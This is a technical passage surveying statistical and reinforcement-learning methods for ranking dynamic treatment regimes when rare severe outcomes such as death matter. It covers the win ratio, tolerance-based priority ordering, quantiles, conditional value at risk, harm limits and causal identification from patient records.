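Trials of heart and kidney drugs increasingly use the win ratio. Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011) developed it in *The win ratio* because the usual composite outcomes count each patient's first event, which is often one of the less important ones. Researchers match treated and control patients by risk or, if matching is impractical, compare every treated patient with every control. In a heart failure trial, the loser of each pair is the patient known to have died of heart disease first. If that doesn't settle the pair, the loser is the patient who went into hospital first, and otherwise the pair is a tie. The win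 ratio is the number of pairs that treated patients win divided by the number they lose. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) cites a trial of the drug empagliflozin with a win ratio of 1.38, which means that treated patients won about 58% of the pairs that weren't tied.

Regime A has a win ratio of 99 against regime B. If the hospital counts only deaths, regime A wins no pairs, loses 1% and ties the rest, so its win ratio drops to 0. Including length of stay, the less important outcome, therefore reverses the result. In *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) criticise the method for giving every level of the hierarchy equal weight and ignoring ties.

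Reporting the win difference, the share of pairs won minus the share lost, would account for the ties. *The win ratio in cardiology trials* discusses it as a measure of absolute benefit. For regime A, it is 0.98 with length of stay and −0.01 without it. The second value shows how few pairs are decided by death, but a win on survival still counts no more than a win on length of stay. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends also analysing each outcome separately.

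Thomsen and colleagues also show that comparing different patients can give the opposite answer to comparing each patient with themselves. Suppose higher scores are better, and three patients would score 1, 3 and 5 with treatment and 6, 2 and 4 without it. Two of the three benefit, so the win ratio within patients is 2. If every treated score is instead compared with every untreated score, the treatment wins three of the nine pairs, for a win ratio of 0.5. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* recommends dividing mixed populations into as many groups of similar patients as possible. The problem doesn't affect regimes A and B, because every patient under regime B has the same outcome.

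### Wins between regimes and cycles

Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, extend the win ratio to regimes with several decisions. They take one patient from each regime and go through the outcomes in order of importance, stopping at the first one that differs by a clinically meaningful margin. A regime's score is the probability that its patient does better on that outcome, and a score above ½ is a win. Regime A loses the 1% of pairs that survival decides and wins the 99% that length of stay decides, so its score is

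0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

The paper's printed formula adds the conditional probabilities, here 0 and 1, without weighting them by how often each outcome decides a pair. The total can then exceed 1, so the weights are necessary.

Duke and colleagues do not use this score to define the best regime, because wins need not be transitive. One regime can beat a second, and the second can beat a third, even though the third beats the first. For example, suppose there are nine possible outcomes, from 1 (death) to 9 (full recovery), and each of three regimes leads to three of them, each a third of the time.

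| Regime | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| C | 3, 5, 7 |
| D | 2, 4, 9 |
| E | 1, 6, 8 |

Regime D beats E, E beats C, and C beats D, each in five of nine pairs. Each winner has a win ratio of 1.25, and no regime is best because each loses to another. E beats C even though a third of patients die under E and none die under C. If the three regimes were doses in the algorithm of Cheng and colleagues, each would get one vote.

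*Success-Odds* (2020) gives a similar cycle with win ratios of 1.36, 1.33 and 1.33, and suggests comparing each option with a mixture of all three. This removes the cycle, but the three options then tie exactly, as regimes C, D and E would. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) derives thresholds for pairs of win ratios that rule out a cycle of three. A hospital can use these thresholds to check that its ranking is consistent, but they don't give deaths more weight.

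### Priority ordering with tolerances

Duke and colleagues' own method compares regimes by their average outcomes instead of comparing pairs of patients. For each outcome, it finds the best average that any regime achieves and treats all regimes within a tolerance δ of that average as equally good. It starts with the most important outcome, drops the regimes outside the tolerance, and continues down the list until the list ends or the next outcome would eliminate every remaining regime. If some regimes pass on every outcome, it picks the one of these that does best on the most important outcome. Otherwise, it picks the remaining regime that does best on the outcome that would have eliminated them all.

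Suppose the first outcome is survival, which is 99% under regime A and 100% under regime B. The second is going home by day 5, which is 99% under A and 0% under B. If the tolerance for survival is half a percentage point, A fails on survival and B wins. If the tolerance is two points, both regimes pass on survival, and A wins because B fails on length of stay. The exception is when the hospital considers the two-day difference in stay unimportant. Both regimes then pass on both outcomes, and B wins because its survival is better.

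This method has an advantage over counting wins because it ranks any fixed set of regimes without cycles. Duke and colleagues also prove that if another regime is meaningfully better than the chosen one on some outcome, it must be meaningfully worse on a more important one.

They also prove that the chosen regime maximises every utility function in a large class that respects the priorities. This guarantee is limited because these functions depend on each regime's average outcomes and on the tolerances, not on how much each patient gains or loses. With a tolerance of two points, regime A maximises all of these functions, even though A has a lower expected value than B for a hospital whose u is below −4.

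The tolerance also stays the same however large the benefit is. With a tolerance of half a point, regime B would still rank higher even if regime A's survivors went home a month earlier. A hospital would need records of many patients to tell whether a regime's death rate is 0.5% or 1%.

Adding a regime can reverse the order of two others, since each tolerance is relative to the best regime available. Suppose regime F sends patients home on day 7 and 0.6% of them die, and the tolerance for survival is 0.5 percentage points. If A and F are the only options, their death rates differ by 0.4 points, which is within the tolerance, so A ranks higher for its shorter length of stay. If regime B, which has no deaths, is added, both A and F fall outside the tolerance, and F ranks above A because fewer patients die under it.

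Duke and colleagues developed the method for a trial of online HIV prevention among adolescent men. The trial's most important outcome was whether participants had sex without a condom with a casual partner. They also estimate which weighted sum of the outcomes the chosen regime comes closest to maximising. A hospital could use such weights to check how much weight its tolerances imply for a death relative to other outcomes.

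### Quantiles

The 5th percentile of a regime's outcomes is the outcome of the patient 5% of the way up from the worst. Under regime A this patient goes home on day 5, because only the lowest 1% die. The 5th percentile is therefore 1 under regime A and 0.95 under regime B, whatever the value of u. The median also ranks regime A above regime B. The ranking can change only below the 1st percentile. At the 0.5th percentile, the outcome under regime A is u, so regime B ranks higher whenever u is below 0.95.

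Quantiles depend only on the order of outcomes, so the hospital could replace 1, 0.95 and u with 3, 2 and 1 without changing how A and B rank at any quantile. The hospital can therefore use clinicians' comparisons to rank regimes by quantile, provided it also knows how often each outcome occurs under each regime. Choosing a lower quantile expresses a stronger aversion to bad outcomes. At the extreme, the hospital would judge each regime by its worst-off patient, which favours B.

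However, a quantile doesn't measure how bad the outcomes below it are. If 4% of patients die under one regime and 4% stay an extra week under another, both regimes can have the same 5th percentile.

A quantile can even stay the same when a change helps some patients and harms none. If the hospital halved regime A's death rate to 0.5%, the 5th percentile wouldn't change. Manski and Mullahy describe a remedy: compare a second quantile whenever the first is tied. If the second is the 0.7th percentile, the safer version of A ranks higher because the patient at that percentile survives. But this remedy doesn't change regime B's ranking, because B is already below A at the 5th percentile.

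Linn, Laber and Stefanski (2018), in *Interactive Q-learning for Probabilities and Quantiles*, extended a form of Q-learning from averages to quantiles. Their method covers two decisions with two treatments each. It starts with a model of the final outcome,

Y = m(H₂) + A₂c(H₂) + ε,

where H₂ is the history at the second decision, A₂ is 1 for one treatment and −1 for the other, and ε is random error. The second decision uses treatment 1 if c(H₂) is positive and the other treatment if it is negative. The average outcome is then m + |c|. For the first decision, the method estimates how m and c will be distributed after each treatment, and chooses the treatment with the higher probability that m + |c| + ε exceeds a threshold λ. Repeating this for many thresholds produces a collection of regimes, and Linn and colleagues prove that one of them comes as close as desired to the best possible quantile.

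Applying ordinary Q-learning to whether Y exceeds a threshold λ is simpler, but Linn and colleagues show that, for a large class of simple models, it gives the same regime for every λ, even though the best regime changes drastically with λ.

The basic version of Linn and colleagues' method is unsuitable for rare bleeds because it assumes that the error, ε, has the same distribution under both treatments. Under this assumption, a treatment can raise or lower a patient's whole range of outcomes, but it can't help 99% of similar patients and kill 1%. If regimes A and B were the options at the second decision, the method would choose between them by their averages, whatever the threshold. Linn and colleagues also describe extensions in which the errors differ between treatments, and handling rare bleeds would require one of these.

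### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome among a chosen worst fraction of patients. With a fraction of 5%, regime A's worst-off group consists of the 1% who die and another 4% who go home on day 5, so its score is

(0.01u + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.8 + 0.2u.

Regime B scores 0.95, so it ranks higher when u is below 0.75, meaning that death is more than five times as bad as two extra days in hospital. The required ratio depends on the chosen fraction.

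| Worst fraction | Regime A's score | B wins when u is below | Death must be worse than two extra days by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (expected value) | 0.99 + 0.01u | −4 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.98 + 0.02u | −1.5 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.9 + 0.1u | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.8 + 0.2u | 0.75 | 5 |
| 1% or less | u | 0.95 | 1 |

This makes comparisons much more useful. The 10,000 comparisons without a reversal showed only that death was at least 16 times as bad as two extra days. That lower bound is too low to determine which regime has the higher expected value, but it is high enough to choose regime B by the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The hospital still needs some cardinal information, but far less than it needs to compare expected values.

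Cui, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Treatment Rules for Censored Data*, use CVaR to choose treatments by survival time. They point out that large gains for patients who are already doing well can outweigh serious losses for vulnerable patients in an average. In their example, the treatment with the slightly higher mean also has much more variable results, and the rule with the best mean does considerably worse for the worst-off half of patients. For a treatment rule d that leads to survival time T(d), they write the average of the worst fraction γ as

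max over α of { α − E[max(α − T(d), 0)] / γ }.

This formula is also the right one for regimes A and B. Cui and colleagues first define the criterion as the average among everyone at or below the γ-quantile, which is equivalent if survival times are continuous. But under regime A, the 5th percentile is going home on day 5, and every patient is at or below that, so the first definition would give the ordinary average over all patients.

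They also propose a related criterion that fixes an average outcome and measures the share of patients, counting from the worst, whose outcomes average to that level. It prefers the regime with the smallest share. If the level is 0.9 and u is −1, the share under regime A is 20%, because 1% of patients at −1 and 19% at 1 average 0.9. No group of patients under regime B has an average that low, so the criterion prefers B.

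CVaR has two serious drawbacks. First, it ignores outcomes outside the worst-off group, so regime A's score would stay the same even if it also cured a lifelong disease in the other 95% of patients. Second, once the death rate reaches the chosen fraction, further deaths don't change the score, so regimes that kill 5% and 50% of patients both score u. In the chemotherapy simulation, more than half of patients died under the best regimen, so the average of the worst 5% would be the same for every regimen unless the time of death affected the score. The fraction therefore has to be well above the death rate but low enough to focus on severe outcomes.

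### A limit on severe events

A hospital can instead set a maximum death rate and choose the regime with the shortest stays among those that meet it. It would choose regime A if the limit is 1% or higher, and regime B if the limit is lower. *Policy learning under constraint* (2026) deals with this kind of problem, maximising a main outcome while controlling an adverse event. This lets clinicians discuss an acceptable death rate without giving death a value.

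Duke and colleagues object that choosing a limit amounts to choosing a composite outcome without saying so. If the limit is 0.5% and the hospital can assign patients to regimes A and B at random, the best solution is to treat half of them under each. A hospital that maximised expected value would choose this mixture only if the two regimes were equally good, which means that u is −4. Any limit between 0 and 1% implies the same value of u, even though nobody at the hospital chose it.

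A limit also creates a sharp boundary. If the limit is 1%, raising the death rate from 0 to 0.99% carries no penalty, but raising it from 0.99% to 1.01% rules out the regime, however much it benefits the other patients.

### Lei and Qu's combination of quantiles and limits

Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, combine a quantile with limits on harm. Their method builds on the line of work that Linn and colleagues began, and allows more than two treatments at each decision. It looks for the regime d that solves

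maximise Q_τ{U(d)} subject to B_m(d) ≤ b_m for every type of harm m,

where Q_τ is the τ-quantile, U is the total benefit over two decisions, and B_m is the average amount of harm m. The method has three main versions. One maximises the quantile of benefit alone, another adds the limits, and the third subtracts a penalty for side effects from the benefit but sets no limits.

The limits should ideally come from clinical safety requirements. Where none exist, Lei and Qu set each limit 15% below the average harm in the patient records. The choice between regimes A and B then depends on current practice. If 1% of the hospital's patients currently die, the limit is 0.85% and regime A fails. If 2% die, the limit is 1.7% and A passes. With τ at 5%, A has the better quantile in both cases, so only the limit protects against the rare death.

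In simulations, the regimes often exceeded the limits. Lei and Qu trained each regime on 500 simulated patients, repeated this 500 times and tested the results on new patients. With two treatments, the version with limits kept a given side effect within its limit in only 11 to 21% of runs, and with four treatments in 10 to 16%. They prove that violations disappear as the data grow, but 500 patients were evidently too few. The side effects affected roughly four in ten patients at each stage, and a limit on a 1% death rate would be much harder to enforce.

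They then applied the method to the records of 3,683 people with depression who went through two rounds of treatment with one of four classes of antidepressant. Benefit was the total reduction in a 27-point depression score, and harm covered 12 kinds of new diagnosis, from insomnia to gastrointestinal bleeding. The table shows the estimated results when the goal was to improve the 10th percentile, averaged over 100 random training-test splits of the data. A negative number means symptoms got worse.

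| Method | 10th percentile of benefit | Average side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Q-learning, adapted to four treatments | −4.27 | 0.467 |
| Lei and Qu, benefit only | −3.59 | 0.164 |
| Lei and Qu, with a penalty | −4.12 | 0.151 |
| Lei and Qu, with limits | −6.53 | 0.293 |

The version that ignored side effects had the highest benefit, but its lead over interactive Q-learning was small compared with the variation between divisions (a standard deviation of 2.6 to 3.7 points). The version with limits had the lowest benefit of the four and more side effects than the version that ignored them. The pattern was similar at the 25th percentile. These results only weakly support using limits to control harm.

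The penalty version contains a hidden value judgment, much like the −60 for death in the chemotherapy simulation. Under the standard settings, a patient who develops all 12 side effects in one stage loses benefit equal to one point on the depression scale. If the side effects have equal weights, a gastrointestinal bleed alone subtracts about 0.03 points. Lei and Qu treat these settings as an assumed preference and try several alternatives, but the largest penalty they test is only 1.5 points.

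The second application used the first 12 hours of records from 16,265 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The treatment was one of four intensities of fluids and vasopressors, and the benefit was the reduction in an organ-failure score. The version with limits had the largest benefits, with a 75th percentile of 3.59 points, compared with 3.08 for the best earlier method, and a 90th percentile of 5.06, compared with 4.69. Its harm score, based on low blood pressure and high lactate, was the highest of the six methods at the 75th percentile and the lowest at the 90th.

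These are upper quantiles, so they describe patients who recovered well. Lei and Qu chose them to promote strong recovery. But a regime could raise the 90th percentile while making the sickest patients worse. Neither the benefit nor the harm score included death, so the sepsis results provide no evidence about preventing rare deaths. The limits also apply to the average over all patients, so a regime can meet them while exposing a small group to much greater harm.

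Lei and Qu prefer quantiles to CVaR partly because CVaR is difficult to optimise one decision at a time. Whether an extra risk to one patient changes the average of the worst 5% of outcomes depends on other patients' outcomes. If 5% of the hospital's patients will die anyway, exposing the others to a risk of bleeding does not change that average. Lei and Qu also cite a proof that a common way of adapting backward calculation to CVaR can miss the best policy, however precise the calculation.

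### Learning a tail criterion from preferences

*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024), short for risk-aware preference-based reinforcement learning, uses trajectory preferences instead of the numerical outcomes that Lei and Qu start from. Its goal is to find the policy with the best CVaR or a similar measure. In each round, the algorithm runs two policies once each and receives a preference between the two trajectories. It tracks all the reward functions and transition probabilities that fit the preferences and trajectories so far, and discards policies that can no longer be the best. For the next round, it picks the two remaining policies whose scores could differ most.

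The main theorem bounds regret, the total amount by which the policies the algorithm runs fall short of the best one. Over K rounds, regret grows roughly in proportion to the square root of K, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. For CVaR of the whole trajectory, the bound is inversely proportional to the chosen fraction, so it is 20 times as large for the worst 5% as for the ordinary average, and 100 times as large for the worst 1%.

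The theorem also covers a nested criterion, which takes the average of the worst fraction again at every step and can be far more cautious. Suppose that 10% of patients under regime A become frail on day 2, and a tenth of those then bleed to death, so 1% die in total, as before. Among frail patients, the worst 5% all die, so the frail state scores u. At the start, the worst 5% of patients all become frail, so regime A also scores u, not 0.8 + 0.2u. If the record didn't include frailty, the score would go back to 0.8 + 0.2u. The nested criterion therefore depends on how much detail the record gives about the course of care. Its regret bound also grows when important states or features are rare, and the paper constructs cases in which this growth is unavoidable.

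The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The algorithm must know exactly how differences in reward determine the probability of each answer and which features of a trajectory matter, and the reward must be a weighted sum of those features. Every trajectory's reward lies between 0 and 1, so under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the worst possible trajectory to the best at least 27% of the time, which is unrealistic for clinicians comparing a fatal bleed with a quick recovery.

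Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues tested the algorithm on an artificial problem with four states and on a simulated running robot. A computer generated the preferences for the robot task from the total reward, so the experiments involved no human judgments. The algorithm also learns by trying policies whose value is still uncertain, so in a hospital some patients would be treated under a policy partly because its risks were not yet known.

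## Identifying the effects of treatment sequences from patient records

A hospital can rank regimes by any of these criteria only if it knows how often each outcome would occur under each regime. Clinicians' comparisons don't provide these frequencies. A clinician who prefers going home on day 5 to a fatal bleed hasn't said which treatment makes either more likely. If the patients who went home early were healthier on arrival, giving their treatment to everyone else may not help them.

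Learning a policy takes two kinds of data. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) use a patient cohort to estimate how treatments change outcomes, and clinicians' comparisons to learn how they rank those outcomes. Their example is the choice between levodopa and dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease, with 13 outcomes that include tremor and hallucinations. A clinician compares two outcome profiles knowing the patient's age, sex and disease duration, but not the treatments, so an opinion about the drugs can't influence the ranking.

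Estimates of how the treatments change outcomes can also help choose which comparisons to request. The algorithm selects the pair expected to be most informative about which drug is better for the target patients. When the drugs' effects differed moderately, it estimated the treatment effect more accurately from 80 comparisons than a standard method did from 120, but it had no advantage when the effects were nearly identical. These tests used a simulated clinician, and the method treats the estimated effects on outcomes as exact. Giordani and colleagues also warn that the learned ranking may be less accurate for groups that are rare in the target population.

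### Three causal assumptions

Records show how patients fared under treatments that their doctors chose. Three assumptions let researchers infer from them how patients would fare under a regime d. For two decisions, consistency means that the recorded measurements and outcome are the potential ones under the treatments the patient actually received:

if A₁ = a₁ and A₂ = a₂, then L₂ = L₂(a₁) and Y = Y(a₁, a₂).

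This assumption fails if one entry in the record covers treatments with different effects. For example, "Warfarin 5 mg" may describe both a patient who takes every tablet and one who skips half. Researchers usually also assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient's outcome. Wang and Tom give vaccination as an exception, because a vaccinated person may protect others.

Sequential ignorability means that, given the recorded history, the choice of treatment is independent of the patient's potential outcomes. With ⊥ for "is independent of", this is

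A₁ ⊥ {L₂(a₁), Y(a₁, a₂)} | H₁ and A₂ ⊥ Y(a₁, a₂) | H₂.

The effects of treatment sequences can still be identified when doctors treat sicker patients differently, but this requires the assumption that the record contains everything about the patient's prognosis that influenced the doctors' choices. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe a violation in sepsis care. Undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis, and therefore the antibiotics, and also worsens the patient's prognosis, so late antibiotics look more harmful than they are. When the assumption fails, the records no longer determine a regime's value, although further assumptions may bound it.

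Positivity means that patients with a given history had some chance of receiving the treatment that the regime would choose for them:

P(Aₖ = dₖ(h) | Hₖ = h) > 0 for every history h that can occur under d.

If doctors never give anticoagulants to patients who have just had a brain haemorrhage, the records cannot show what would happen under a regime that does. Wang and Tom note that a regression can fill such gaps by extrapolating, but the estimate then depends on the form of the regression and not on what happened to any patient. Lei and Qu make the stricter assumption that every treatment's probability stays above a fixed minimum. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), positivity determines which regimes the data can identify, and the other assumptions give the data a causal meaning.

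### The g-formula

The g-formula expresses a regime's value using only quantities that researchers can calculate from records. Let a₁ and a₂ be the treatments that regime d chooses for a patient with measurements l₁ and l₂. Among patients who start with l₁,

E[Y(d) | l₁] = E[Y(d) | l₁, a₁]

because, by sequential ignorability, patients who received a₁ have the same average potential outcome as other patients with the same l₁. The next step averages over the second measurement:

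E[Y(d) | l₁, a₁] = Σ P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) · E[Y(d) | l₁, a₁, l₂], summing over l₂.

Sequential ignorability at the second decision allows a₂ to join the conditions in the last term, and consistency then replaces the potential outcome Y(d) with the recorded outcome Y. Averaging over l₁ gives

V(d) = Σ P(l₁) · P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) · E[Y | l₁, a₁, l₂, a₂], summing over l₁ and l₂.

Positivity ensures that there are patients from whom to calculate each average.

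*Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) gives an example with 15,000 hypothetical patients. To make it concrete, suppose that patients are randomly assigned to receive a drug or not at the first visit. Some patients then develop a complication, and doctors decide who gets the drug at the second visit. The outcome is death.

| Drug at first visit | Complication | Drug at second visit | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
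|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 630 | 567 | 90% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5,670 | 4,536 | 80% |
| No | No | No | 3,360 | 1,008 | 30% |
| No | No | Yes | 840 | 294 | 35% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 180 | 108 | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 720 | 576 | 80% |
| Yes | No | No | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1,800 | 720 | 40% |

Of the 3,990 patients who never got the drug, 1,575 (39%) died, compared with 1,296 (51%) of the 2,520 who got it twice. The drug appears to increase the risk of death.

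The g-formula gives the opposite result. Without the drug at the first visit, 60% of patients develop the complication, so the risk of death under a policy of never treating is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. With the drug, only 20% develop it, so the risk under a policy of always treating is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. The simple comparison was misleading because doctors gave the drug to 90% of the patients who developed the complication after not receiving it at the first visit. Patients with the complication therefore make up only 16% of the never-treated group, instead of 60%.

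Ordinary adjustment for the complication hides the benefit of the first dose, which works partly by preventing it. Overall, 48% of patients develop the complication, and applying that figure to both policies gives a risk of 59% for each. *gfoRmula*, which presents software for these calculations, gives a real example from HIV treatment. A patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune function, predicts both later treatment and death, but earlier treatment also changes it.

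### The importance-sampling formula

Researchers can also calculate a regime's value by reweighting patients. Let πₖ be the behaviour policy, the probability that doctors chose each treatment at decision k. The probability of a complete record is

P(l₁) · π₁(a₁ | h₁) · P(l₂ | h₁, a₁) · π₂(a₂ | h₂) · P(y | h₂, a₂).

A new regime changes only the two π terms. Keeping the patients whose treatments match the regime, and dividing by these two terms, leaves the same terms as in the g-formula. The value is therefore

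V(d) = E[ I · Y / (π₁(A₁ | H₁) · π₂(A₂ | H₂)) ],

where I is 1 if both of the patient's treatments match the regime and 0 otherwise. For a policy that chooses treatments at random, Namkoong and colleagues multiply Y by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the behaviour policy's probability at each decision.

In the example, an untreated patient with the complication had a 70% chance of not getting the drug at the first visit and a 10% chance of not getting it at the second. Each of these patients has a weight of 1/(0.7 × 0.1), or about 14.3, so the 630 of them represent 9,000 patients, of whom 8,100 die. Untreated patients without the complication have a weight of about 1.8 and represent 6,000, of whom 1,800 die. In total, 9,900 of the 15,000 patients die, which is again 66%. This method needs a model of how doctors choose treatments but not of how patients respond. If the outcome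 is rare, a few patients with large weights determine the estimate, which makes it unstable.

### Q-learning with one final outcome

The same table shows how Q-learning finds the best regime when the only feedback is whether the patient survives. Q-learning starts with the second visit.

| Drug at first visit | Complication | Survival without a second dose | Survival with a second dose | Best choice |
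|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 10% | 20% | Treat |
| No | No | 70% | 65% | Don't treat |
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 20% | Don't treat |
| Yes | No | 50% | 60% | Treat |

For the first visit, the algorithm calculates the chance of survival under each choice, assuming the doctor will make the best choice at the second. If the patient gets the drug now, the chance of survival is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 60% = 56%. Without the drug, it is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 70% = 40%. The best regime therefore gives the drug at the first visit and repeats it only if the patient has no complication. It saves four more patients in every hundred than always treating.

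A regime that responds to the complication needs a stronger form of ignorability than a fixed sequence does. Random assignment at the first visit guarantees it for the first decision, but for the second decision, the table must include everything that guided the doctors' choice. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012) stresses that the learned rules may not be optimal unless all the causal assumptions hold.

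Real records contain too many variables for a table, so researchers use regressions, which are easy to get wrong. Suppose the benefit of a second dose is linear in L₂, ψ₀ + ψ₁L₂. Doctors following the best rule give the dose only when this benefit is positive, so the gain is max(0, ψ₀ + ψ₁L₂), which has a kink at zero. Wang and Tom show that averaging this gain over L₂ produces a curve that a linear regression for the first decision fits poorly, so that regression can be wrong even if the one for the last decision is right. A related method, A-learning, models only the difference between treatments, which is all a decision requires.

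### Protection against one wrong model

Doubly robust estimators combine predicted outcomes with weights. Let Q₁ be the outcome predicted at the first visit if the patient follows regime d, and let Q₂ be the prediction updated at the second visit. Let I₁ be 1 if the first treatment matches the regime, and I₂ be 1 if both do. The estimate is the average over all patients of

Q₁ + (I₁/π₁) · (Q₂ − Q₁) + (I₂/(π₁π₂)) · (Y − Q₂).

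The last two terms correct the predictions using what happened to patients who followed the regime. These corrections average to zero if the predictions are right, even with the wrong weights, and they cancel any errors in the predictions if the weights are right.

Suppose researchers want to estimate the death rate under a policy of never treating, but their outcome model leaves out the complication and predicts 39% for everyone. With the correct weights, the corrections add 27 percentage points, and the estimate is 66%. Suppose instead that the outcome model is right, but the treatment model leaves out the complication and gives every patient who went untreated at first the same chance of going untreated again. The estimate is still 66%. If both models leave out the complication, the estimate is 39%.

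Both models use the same records, so neither can correct for undiagnosed heart failure. Combining them can also give a somewhat less precise estimate than the outcome model alone. Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, tested an extension of this estimator on 2,000 simulated patients. Its standard error was 0.63, compared with 0.48 for an outcome model alone and 2.25 for weights alone.

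### Replacing the outcome with a preference score

A hospital that has learned a reward model from comparisons can use a trajectory's score R(τ) in place of Y. The value of a regime becomes the average score of the trajectories it would produce, and the formulas are otherwise the same. They now need one more assumption, which is that a score means the same for trajectories produced by the new policy as for those the raters saw. If U is how good a course of care really was by the clinicians' standards, then

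E[U | τ, new policy] = E[U | τ, usual care] = R(τ).

This can fail if the reward model is given less of a trajectory than the raters saw. In the drug example, among patients who didn't get the drug at the first visit and developed the complication, 81% died. Most of these patients had received the drug at the second visit. Suppose clinicians rate complete courses, but the reward model's only input is whether the complication occurred. At best, it will learn that the complication is associated with an 81% risk of death. Under a policy of never treating, that risk is 90%, so the model's score would understate it.

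The sepsis rewards of Tan and colleagues have this weakness. Their trajectories stop 48 hours after diagnosis, so even without confounding, the scores could measure only how patients fare when they receive usual care afterward.

Raters' standards may also depend on usual care. A clinician may consider a seven-day stay good because most patients stay for nine days. If a new policy sends most patients home after five days, the same clinician might consider a seven-day stay disappointing.

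The new policy may also produce trajectories unlike any that clinicians have rated. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm can learn a policy as good as any target policy from a manageable number of comparisons, provided the data cover the target policy. It also proves that some such condition is necessary. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that the comparisons, as well as the patient records, have to cover the best policy. Among 10,000 hospital records of regime A, about 100 end in a fatal bleed, but a random sample of 50 for clinicians to compare has a 61% chance of containing none. Covering whole trajectories is also harder than covering single decisions, and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines when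 covering single decisions is enough.

### Death during care

Wang and Tom's derivation assumes that nobody dies or drops out. In Park and colleagues' example, 15% of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Boston, die before the final measurement at 48 hours. If the outcome is a score for organ function, these patients have no outcome. Statisticians call this truncation by death. It differs from censoring, where a patient who leaves the study still has an outcome but nobody records it. Treating death as censoring means estimating the scores that the patients who died would have had if they had survived.

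Park and colleagues instead evaluate regimes among always-survivors, the patients who would survive under every possible treatment sequence. Nobody can tell exactly who they are, so the method needs more assumptions. One is that treatment never kills a patient who would have survived without it. Another is that always-survivors have the same average outcomes as all observed survivors with the same recorded history and treatment. In simulations where about a third of patients died, policies learned this way made the right decision for 99.2% of always-survivors, slightly more than the 98.7% when the researchers treated deaths as censoring.

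*Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (Huang and Jiang, 2026) drops the second assumption and calculates bounds for a single treatment decision. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would survive without treatment and 95 with it, and 76 of those 95 would recover well. The treatment saves five patients. If all five recover well, so do 71 of the 90 who would have survived anyway, or 79%. If none of the five do, then 76 of the 90 do, or 84%, and the data can't narrow this range further.

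This criterion works poorly when deaths are rare. Everyone survives under regime B, so the always-survivors are the 99% who would also survive under regime A. All of them go home sooner under A, so A ranks higher however bad death is. Huang and Jiang warn that a policy can do well among always-survivors while causing deaths among other patients. They therefore require a new policy to have at least as high a survival rate as a benchmark policy. This rules out A if B is the benchmark, but if A is the benchmark, both regimes qualify and A still ranks higher.

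Trajectory preferences avoid the problem of undefined outcomes, because clinicians can rank a death against any other ending. But deaths also shorten trajectories, which matters when a reward model adds up scores across steps. If every four-hour step in intensive care scores −0.2, a patient who dies after five steps has a total of −1, and one who survives all 18 has −3.6. The early death gets the higher total unless the model also learns a large penalty for death.

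### Loss to follow-up

Patients who leave before the end of care have no final outcome for clinicians to judge, so a hospital that compares only complete trajectories excludes them. The usual correction gives more weight to similar patients who stayed. If half of the frail patients drop out, each remaining one counts twice. This works only if patients who leave fare as well on average as patients with the same recorded history who stay.

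That assumption fails if a patient misses the next visit because they bled to death at home. Suppose half of regime A's fatal bleeds happen after discharge, and the hospital's records end then. Regime A's death rate will appear to be 0.5% instead of 1%. Regime B will then seem to have the higher expected value only if death is more than 200 times as bad as two extra days in hospital, when the true threshold is 100 times. Weighting the remaining patients can't correct this, because the records list those deaths as successful discharges. The hospital would have to find them in another source, such as a death register.

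### What a sequential randomised trial guarantees

A sequential multiple assignment randomised trial assigns treatment at random at each stage, so sequential ignorability holds by design. The importance-sampling weights are also exact, so a doubly robust estimate doesn't require a correct outcome model. Positivity holds only for the options in the trial. If patients who respond to their first treatment always continue with it, the trial can't evaluate a regime that switches them to another one. Patients can also still fail to take their tablets or miss the last visit.

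These trials are usually too small to measure rare outcomes. *MCMTC*, a guide to designing studies of digital health interventions, describes a trial with 400 participants. Each starts with one of two interventions, and after two weeks the trial randomly assigns those who haven't responded to one of two further options. If half the participants don't respond, each first intervention has 100 responders and 100 non-responders, and 50 of the non-responders get each further option. Each of the trial's four regimes then has 150 participants who follow it, 100 responders and 50 non-responders.

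Investigators would need the equivalent of about 4,700 patients on each regime to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates of 1% and 0.5%. With this design, that would take a trial of roughly 14,000 people. Investigators normally choose the sample size for the primary outcome, as the planning software described in *SMARTAR* does, and that outcome is often much more common than a fatal bleed. Adding a third randomisation would leave even fewer patients on each regime.

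## Learning from feedback given only at the end of care

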